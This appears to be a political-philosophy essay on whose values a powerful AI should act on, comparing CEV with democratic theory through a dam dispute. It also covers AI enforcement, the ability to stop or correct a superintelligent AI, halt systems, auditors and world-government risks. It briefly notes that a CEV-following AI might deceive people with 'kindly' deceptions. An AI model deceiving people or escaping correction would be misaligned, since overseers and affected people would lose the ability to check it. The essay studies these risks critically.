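Song supports a demos the size of a state by pointing out that people care most about those with whom they share institutions. For an AI whose actions reach beyond the state, the same fact seems to support a larger base, meaning the group whose idealized values the AI acts on. Suppose that even after reflection, Swedes cared ten times as much about a Swede as about a Dane. An AI with a Swedish base might well put a nuclear plant at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. If Danes were in the base too,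 their own wishes would count against the plant, however little the Swedes cared about them. The less people care about outsiders, the more the outsiders need to be included in the base themselves. This argument wouldn't apply to an AI that could affect only one country.

The choice of base could also change how much the AI predicts people would care about one another. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict what people would be like if they "had grown up farther together". If shared institutions create solidarity, the AI might predict that Swedes who had developed only alongside other Swedes would care less about Danes than Swedes who had developed alongside everyone.

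### A new base for each decision

An AI could avoid most of the difficulties that Song sees in changing electorates. It could predict which families a landfill would affect and extrapolate the volitions of that group for that decision only. Nobody would have to find out who the other voters were, and no party would need time to build a reputation. The AI could also keep track of people's stakes across thousands of decisions, so it could balance a decision about Ana's bus route against one about Ben's harbour even if the two didn't share a demos.

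Someone would still have to write the rule for who counts as affected, and leaving that to idealized people would bring back the regress. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this point about CEV itself, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

If the base were everyone alive, it might not need to change. CEV takes account of how strongly people want things, so people living downwind of a landfill would have much more effect on where it went than people with no interest in it, who would have little. This resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighting by stakes, except that some people feel strongly about matters that hardly affect them. Someone opposed to green shoes, for example, might care more about them than anyone who wears them. The AI would need to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and there is no agreed unit for that.

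Yudkowsky has another reason to begin with a collective decision. Idealized humanity could later give each person control over their own life, but if the AI granted individual wishes from the start, people would have no way to rewrite the rules for how those wishes interact. He compares this to a one-way hatch. He doesn't apply the argument to states, but it seems to extend to them. Idealized humanity could leave hospitals and schools to each country, whereas an AI that began with one country's citizens would include foreigners in the decision only if those citizens would want it to.

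### Being modelled and having a say

An AI could model everyone accurately and weigh their wishes equally without asking them anything. Whether failing to ask them is a serious defect depends on what kind of justification people are owed when someone coerces them.

Song distinguishes two kinds of justification. Liberal theorists tend to look for a hypothetical justification, for instance by asking whether anyone subject to a law could reasonably reject it. Democratic theorists require an actual justification, in which the people subject to the law can take part in making it, directly or through representatives. Abizadeh draws the same distinction, saying that just laws could still lack democratic legitimacy if they were "the edicts of an enlightened autocrat". Song adds that the contrast may be overstated, since many liberals, including Rawls, also want people to participate.

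By this distinction, CEV offers only a hypothetical justification. This is an inference, since neither Song nor Abizadeh discusses CEV. CEV may also fail the liberal test, because people could want something after reflection that others could reasonably reject. For example, if 80 percent of idealized humanity wanted to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, the minority could reasonably object.

Suppose the AI predicts that Eva would agree to close her village school if she thought about it for long enough. Eva has heard the arguments and wants to keep it open. Yudkowsky thinks that between friends, her stated wish settles the matter, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. A reliable AI would remove both worries, but Eva may also object that closing the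 school is partly her decision, and a more accurate prediction doesn't answer that objection.

Abizadeh leaves open whether democratic legitimacy requires people to participate in person or allows them to act through representatives. His test is whether they can see themselves as free and equal authors of the laws that bind them. The model might therefore be said to represent Eva, much as a member of parliament does. But Eva can tell her member of parliament what she thinks and vote for someone else next time, whereas people whom an AI merely simulates cannot see, sanction or correct the system, as Low and colleagues point out. An agent that Eva had chosen and could correct would be closer to a representative, even if she seldom checked it. Yudkowsky would give her less access. He guesses that people would suffer if CEV argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should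 work out their own philosophies.

*Position* (2026), a paper on what values AI should have, criticises CEV for being "volitional all the way down". An AI following CEV would deceive real people if it concluded that idealized people would approve of a kindly deception. The paper argues for forbidding this whatever anyone's idealized self wanted. A ban on deception would help Eva find out what was happening to her school, but it wouldn't give her a say in it, and she would have had no part in writing the ban.

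### Whether an AI's values can coerce

Eva's objection is strongest if the AI coerces her. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its developers gave it. It doesn't coerce its user if she can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher, but it might if everyone had to shop through it. On this account, the people who choose the AI's values do the coercing, through the AI. A superintelligence that acted for the whole world might leave people with no alternative, so its builders would owe them a justification.

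A narrower view of coercion would make little difference. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* replies to Abizadeh that only people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to coercion are owed democratic justification. This condition might exclude a foreigner whom a border guard turns away once, but it would deny hardly anyone a say over a superintelligence that nobody could escape.

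Steingrüber and Baum explain why the people affected by an AI might need a say in its values. We don't know which values are correct, so we can't justify an AI's values by showing that they are true. Supporters of democratic approaches want to justify them by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this solves the problem, because voting and deliberation also rest on values that some people may reject, such as the equality of voters. The people affected might also agree on too little to guide an AI. CEV has both problems too, because someone has to choose whose values to idealize and how, and idealized people may agree on very little.

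Abizadeh gives two possible reasons why personal autonomy might require self-government. One is that people need democratic institutions to protect their autonomy from others. If that were the only reason, an AI that protected autonomy more reliably might replace those institutions, though people would need good evidence of its reliability before giving up their votes. The other is that coercion is compatible with autonomy only if people can see themselves as authors of the rules. Reliable protection would then not be enough. Abizadeh notes that a slave lacks independence even if the master leaves plenty of good options open.

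Yudkowsky writes that CEV "has no moral authority", and describes its likely role as emergency first aid. As people became wiser, their actual votes would come to determine what the AI did. This is the best defence of CEV against the charge that it ignores people's actual choices. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably consent, and ask her about further treatment once she wakes up. But most of the people whose volitions CEV would extrapolate can already say what they want. Their votes would take over only when their decisions had become consistent enough with their extrapolated volitions, so they couldn't end the emergency by voting to end it.

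### The case for a state-sized base

If all that matters is giving everyone's wishes equal weight, Song's argument gives little support to a base the size of a state. Nobody has to vote or study the issues, and limited solidarity is a reason to include foreigners. Stable membership also matters less. Her case then rests on the need for someone to enforce decisions, protect rights and answer for mistakes, which may or may not require a state.

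Another argument for a smaller base, which is not Song's, is that people in one country might agree on more than humanity does, so an AI that served only them could do more for them. Norwegians might agree after reflection on how to run hospitals, while people across the world might agree only that everyone should have access to one. But a worldwide base could leave Norwegian hospitals to Norwegians. It would restrict them mainly when their plans affected other people, as the dam affected the country downstream.

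If people are entitled to an actual say, choosing a different base won't make the AI democratic. Whether the base were all Norwegians or all of humanity, the AI would predict people's wishes instead of asking them. A referendum on whether to start the AI would raise the boundary problem again and would give no say to people born later.

Norway could instead use the AI as an adviser. Voters and their parliament could accept or reject its published predictions of what Norwegians would want after reflection. Norwegians would then have a say, so Song's concerns about turnout, information and solidarity would apply again, along with the question of whether to ask the Danes.

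## Who would enforce, protect rights and answer to people when an AI acts

An AI that only advised Norwegians would leave enforcement with Norwegian courts and police. Other arrangements would give the AI some or all of that power. Under the institutional argument, whose values the AI should serve depends partly on how much power it has and over whom.

Suppose the world consists of an upstream country of 60 people and a downstream country of 40. The upstream country wants to dam the river they share. The dam would give each upstream resident electricity worth €1,000 a year, or €60,000 in total, and cost each downstream resident €1,200 a year in lost harvests. If the upstream country paid each downstream resident €1,300 a year, or €52,000 in total, it would have €8,000 left and both sides would gain. Suppose all 100 people would accept this deal after reflection, although the 60 would be richer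 if they built the dam and paid nothing.

An AI could be involved in four ways. Song has not discussed any of them, so the last column applies her reasons to them.

| Arrangement | Who compels | Who protects rights | Who can contest or stop a decision | Base the institutional argument favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and a state enforces | Upstream officials and police | Upstream courts | Upstream voters, parliament and courts | Upstream residents |
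| The AI enforces within one state | The AI, upstream only | Courts, if the AI carries out their rulings | Whoever controls the AI, and courts or voters who can control them | Upstream residents |
| The AI serves one state's people but acts worldwide | The AI, in both countries | Nobody, for people downstream | Whoever controls the AI upstream | Both countries, unless the AI's reach shrinks |
| The AI serves and acts on everyone | The AI, in both countries | The AI | Nobody, unless people keep a working way to stop it | Both countries |

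### An adviser to one state

In the first arrangement, the AI publishes a prediction of what upstream residents would want, and their parliament decides whether to build. Residents who dislike the decision can sue, protest or vote for someone else. People downstream are in the same position as the Danes near Barsebäck.

Parliament could also ask the AI what people downstream would want, which would probably reveal the deal. The two governments could put it in a treaty, but the dam would be built first and the payments would follow for decades. Once the water is behind the dam, the upstream country has little reason to keep paying, and no court has power over both countries. This is Hobbes's problem of assurance again. Even if the AI correctly predicts that everyone would accept a deal, they may not keep it.

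An adviser can also end up making the decisions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as they were warned about its limitations and didn't let it determine the sentence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that judges can keep advice separate from decision as long as they can form their own judgement. A member of parliament who couldn't follow an AI's reasoning, but knew that its last fifty forecasts had been right, would find it hard to justify voting against the next one. Nobody can check predictions of people's idealized values, so those predictions have no such record, and parliament would have a better reason to keep deciding for itself.

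### An enforcer inside one state

In the second arrangement, the AI also carries out upstream law by collecting taxes, detecting offences and imposing penalties. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI systems to write and interpret law as well as enforce it. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally.

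Human officials miss many minor offences. AI systems might detect and punish every one, which Kolt calls perfect enforcement. This would have some advantages for democracy. An overstretched tax office can't deter evasion once too many people evade, but an AI that caught all of them could. It would also treat a banker's evasion the same way as a waiter's.

Kolt worries that perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, and that it might punish people before they could challenge a law in court. Sex between men was still a crime in Northern Ireland in 1976, when police searched the home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a Belfast gay rights campaigner, and questioned him about his sex life. Prosecutors decided not to charge him. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 1981 that the law violated his right to a private life, and the British government changed it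 the next year. Perfect enforcement could have put him and many of his fellow campaigners in prison long before that.

Perfect enforcement might also speed up the repeal of laws that nearly everyone breaks. If drivers got a fine every time they went slightly over the speed limit, voters would soon demand a change. But they wouldn't demand one for a law that burdens only a minority. An AI acting on idealized values might refuse to enforce an unjust law. If it had misjudged those values, though, it would punish the people best placed to show its mistake.

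People also need to be able to find out what the law requires. Kolt points out that an AI could change rules faster than people could learn them, or justify them with reasoning that no human could follow. Rules that adapted in real time would not be as general or public as law is expected to be, and would amount to arbitrary power. CEV is open to this objection because Yudkowsky thinks it probably shouldn't show people its reasoning.

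Human enforcers can refuse to act. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a crossing in the Berlin Wall, opened the gate to a crowd without orders. A government whose AI did the work of its police wouldn't depend on people like him. Kolt warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the AI, such as a company or an authoritarian government. A court could rule against the controller, but to enforce the ruling, the state would have to keep human police, or a separate AI, that the controller couldn't direct.

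The institutional argument supports a base made up of everyone who lives upstream, including residents without citizenship, because the AI has power over all of them. This base does little for people downstream. The AI could collect taxes to compensate them, but only while the upstream country wanted to pay.

### An AI whose power extends beyond the people it serves

In the third arrangement, the AI can act anywhere but still serves only the 60 people upstream. It builds the dam without compensating the people downstream, unless those upstream care enough about their neighbours to pay anyway. When people downstream dig a channel to divert some of the water, the AI disables their machines. They now live under an enforcer that gives their wishes no weight, and no court or government can protect them from it.

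Song argues that the demos should match the state partly because the state enforces decisions and secures rights. If the demos should match the reach of whoever enforces its decisions, a change in that reach is a reason to change the demos. An AI that can compel people in two countries should therefore serve the people of both. If it can compel everyone in the world, the same reasoning supports a worldwide demos.

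This reasoning depends on where the AI has power, not on where its decisions have effects. If the AI could build the dam but had no power downstream, people there would lose their harvests without being subject to the AI's power. The all-affected principle would include them in the base, but the premise about enforcement would not.

Reducing the AI's reach would also restore the match. This is Miller's remedy of changing the domain instead of the constituency, and people downstream might prefer it. If the AI followed the majority, including them in a base of 100 would not help them, since they would lose by 60 to 40. Similarly, a vote in Canadian elections did not give the Saanich back control of their land. But someone would have to be able to keep the AI within its limits.

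### Coercion without commands

An AI can also coerce people without giving them orders. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority, which gives other people reasons to act, from coercive power, which restricts what they can do. A passenger in a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed can't go any faster, even though she has received no command to slow down. Steingrüber and Baum consider coercion the more pressing worry, since the question of authority arises only when an AI issues commands or makes claims on people.

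Some people oppose this coercion on the grounds that nobody knows which values are correct. In one of their objections, Steingrüber and Baum ask how people that uncertain about values can be sure that coercion needs a justification. But they suggest that we may be more certain of some moral claims than others. Someone could be confident that coercion needs a justification and still be unsure whether eating meat is wrong.

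An AI's limits coerce only people who can't easily go elsewhere, so Steingrüber and Baum suggest, as one remedy, always having several AIs with different values available. This may offer less choice than it seems to. Kolt expects developers to build many AI agents on a handful of underlying models, and the agents would inherit those models' values.

The remedy wouldn't work for the dam even if the AIs were very different. A farmer downstream can't choose an AI that leaves the river flowing while someone upstream chooses one that dams it. If both AIs could enforce their answers, they would be like Kant's buyer and owner, each trying to take the horse by force. People need one answer for decisions like this, and whoever sets the AI's values imposes that answer on those who disagree.

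### One AI for everyone

In the fourth arrangement, the AI serves all 100 people and has power over all of them. If it follows the majority's material interests, it builds the dam without compensation. If it acts only where people agree, as CEV is supposed to, it builds the dam and makes the upstream country pay. It can also keep enforcing the payments as long as the dam stands, which a treaty between the two countries couldn't guarantee.

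But if the AI misjudges what people would want, no other power can correct it. Kant's objection that a universal monarchy would become a despotism also applies, because putting everyone in the base doesn't give anyone the means to resist. Neither the 40 people downstream nor the 60 upstream would have anywhere to flee. The premise about enforcement therefore supports a worldwide base for an AI with worldwide power, but it isn't a reason to build such an AI.

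Rost examines whether people could keep a superintelligent AI within narrower limits. Rost imagines an AI with one defined job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, while human governments keep all their other powers. The governments can suspend or replace the AI and must renew its authority periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

The test has six parts. The AI's authority must be legitimate, and people must be able to hold it to account and to correct it or shut it down. The AI must not dominate people, its powers must stay within their limits, and the wider system of government must survive if the AI fails. Rost finds that the arrangement's difficulties with accountability and correction depend at least partly on technical progress, while its problems with the other four parts are structural.

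Better design might solve two of the structural problems. The first is that a single AI would be a single point of failure, which several AIs that check one another might avoid. The second is that the AI's powers would tend to grow. Parliaments might give it more work because it had done well, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis, and the boundary of its job might be unclear. An AI in charge of the river, for instance, could argue that it also needed to control irrigation and electricity prices. Rost suggests that independent courts might enforce limits on its mandate.

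Rost thinks the other two problems, legitimacy and domination, would need new political theory. Even with full access to how the AI works, citizens can't assess a public justification if no human can follow the reasoning behind it. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, an agent dominates people if it has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not it uses that power. Replacing an official can end that official's domination, but it can't remove a gap in ability between humans and an AI.

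The reasons for the accountability result are especially relevant to Song. Rost divides accountability into transparency, having to justify decisions, and being subject to sanctions. A central bank can be weak in one of these and strong in the others. For example, its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. With a superintelligent AI, all three would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge the AI's performance for themselves.

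This worry is less serious where people can easily observe the results. A farmer downstream doesn't need to understand the AI's reasoning to see that the river is dry or that her €1,300 hasn't arrived. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to matters that people can judge by their outcomes. CEV hardly fits this restriction, because its standard of success is what idealized people would want, which actual people can't observe.

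One might object that Rost takes these requirements from democratic theory, so an AI that nobody can understand is bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent AI could ever have passed it. The test is also very strict. A proposal that fails any one of the six requirements counts as inadequate, yet Rost concedes that actual institutions don't meet all six perfectly.

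### Checks on CEV's output

Yudkowsky's comparison of CEV to emergency first aid suggests a temporary authority. Rome had a similar arrangement, giving a dictator full power in an emergency for at most six months. According to the traditional story, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, and because they expected him to give up power and could punish him if he didn't. None of this would be true of a superintelligent AI that people couldn't punish.

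Arbital proposes some checks before CEV gains any power. If the builders look at what CEV would do, they may catch a disastrous mistake, but they may also override a good result because they dislike it. For example, ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle.

One suggestion is to let a single volunteer look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer were "stop", the builders would learn nothing else, so they couldn't keep adjusting the AI until it gave them what they wanted. Arbital mentions possibly putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

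This might catch an obvious disaster, but it provides hardly any accountability, which Theuns, following Philp, takes to require informing people and giving them reasons they can reject. In the river example, nobody informs the other 99 people, and the reviewer owes them no explanation. If the reviewer came from upstream, the 40 people downstream would have to rely on a stranger's conscience. The explosives would also give the reviewer a strong reason to approve a doubtful plan.

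A more elaborate check guards against the possibility that most people's idealized values turn out to be cruel. The AI would first work out everyone's CEV. It would then extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and let their idealized selves accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would fall back on extrapolating everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's idealized decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors' idealized selves would vote on this result too, and if they rejected it, the AI would shut down safely.

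Suppose the 60 people upstream paid for the AI and the 40 downstream contributed nothing. Only the people upstream would then have a part in the veto, and only through the AI's model of them. Arbital's proposal limits the damage by letting contributors accept or reject the plan but not rewrite it. They are also supposed to consider only whether the plan is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better, so they shouldn't veto it just because it makes them pay for the dam. But nobody outside the AI could check whether its model of them had followed this rule.

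The fallback could change the balance between the countries. If half the people upstream would ignore everyone else's welfare once they had unchecked power, and the AI left them out entirely, the base would have 30 people from upstream and 40 from downstream. Arbital defends leaving them out as a kind of poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to act unilaterally can't complain if others do it to them. But the 30 people left out would lose their influence because of a prediction about what they would do with power they have never had, and they would have no chance to appeal.

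All these checks also happen too early, because they would end before CEV had affected anybody. The council that approved the landfill had to face voters who had lived with the smell. To hold CEV accountable, people would need to be able to stop it after seeing what it did. The builders might resist giving people that power, because a majority upstream could use it to stop paying compensation.

### Who should lead the first project

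The people who build the first very powerful AI may choose which arrangement everyone gets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, could become a world government in practice. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project controlling it might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

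Forethought argues that this possibility counts in favour of a project led by governments rather than a company. Shareholders and boards were never meant to govern political power, and a chief executive with a superintelligent AI might be able to ignore them. Governments have more legitimacy and more experience controlling power democratically. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, probably in a hurry and without involving other countries.

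But Forethought also thinks a company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and step in. That could be a reason to prefer a company, since it has a more powerful authority above it, at least at first, while a project run by the most powerful government may have none. Forethought's solution is to involve several governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

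It favours a coalition of democracies over a worldwide democracy, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. It also argues that widening control from one person to 100 million increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while widening it again to eight billion adds only a further 80-fold increase. In the river example, replacing an upstream dictator with all 60 upstream residents increases the number represented 60-fold, and adding the 40 people downstream increases it only about 1.7-fold. Yet only the second step gives those 40 people any representation. Counting in multiples measures how widely the members share power, but it gives little weight to what happens to everyone left out.

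Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a date for negotiating a new one, as happened with Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. It also proposes giving countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. The people affected could rely on such an assurance only as far as they could respond if the coalition broke it. Once the project had gained worldwide power, they might have no way to respond to that or to a broken promise to renegotiate.

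Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes. Otherwise, a country could seize control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought notes that fixed shares could become very unequal as populations changed. Its recommendations are tentative, and it claims only that the prospect of world government makes these features more desirable.

### Who can stop or inspect AI systems now

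At present, the people who can stop an advanced AI system fastest usually work for the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains models in isolated computing environments during research and monitors them closely when its own staff use them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt system that connects to every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if it goes down itself.

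Under another OpenAI rule, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm. If they can't, the company halts the process. This is better than CEV's single reviewer in one respect, because staff can intervene repeatedly while a model is running. But they answer to the company, and someone outside it who objects to what a model is doing can't halt it.

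Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have independent committees of their boards review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors can find out things that the public can't, but that provides accountability only if someone learns the results and can act on them.

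Governments have their own inspectors, but they may not be independent of the politicians in office. The United States has a centre for AI standards within the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence.

AI companies do have some legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its safety practices have to fit California's law on advanced AI and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The EU act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but not to switch off a model that the company is using inside its own data centre in the United States.

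### Values that a state requires

Some governments already tell companies which values their AI should follow. China's 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical document recommends testing models on questions they should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Unlike China's rules, the order applies to what the government buys, not to what the public can use.

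Both governments wrote the standards themselves, without trying to work out what their people would want after reflection. An AI with a state-sized base might easily end up serving the values that a government attributes to its people. Americans can at least vote for a president who will withdraw the order, but people in China have no comparable way to change their country's rules.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) proposes that a country adopt the rules for an AI through institutions its people already recognise, such as a legislature, publish the reasons for those rules, and revise them through public procedures. Anyone seriously affected by one of the AI's decisions could get an impartial review, and a remedy if the decision was wrong. This is much closer to accountability than any of the checks on CEV, because actual people could read the reasons and challenge the results.

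Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to power, that its use is rightful. People can believe this about rules that treat some of them badly. Abiri cites a study in which Chinese respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had a legal form. Public acceptance is therefore not enough for Song's purposes; the procedure also has to give people equal standing.

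Abiri argues that no single global design can win recognition everywhere, and suggests that each country could add its own rules to a basic set of rules for models used worldwide. That could work for an AI that answers questions about religion or politics, because it could answer differently in each country. Separate national rules wouldn't settle the dispute over the dam if the upstream country's rules required the AI to build it and the downstream country's rules forbade it.
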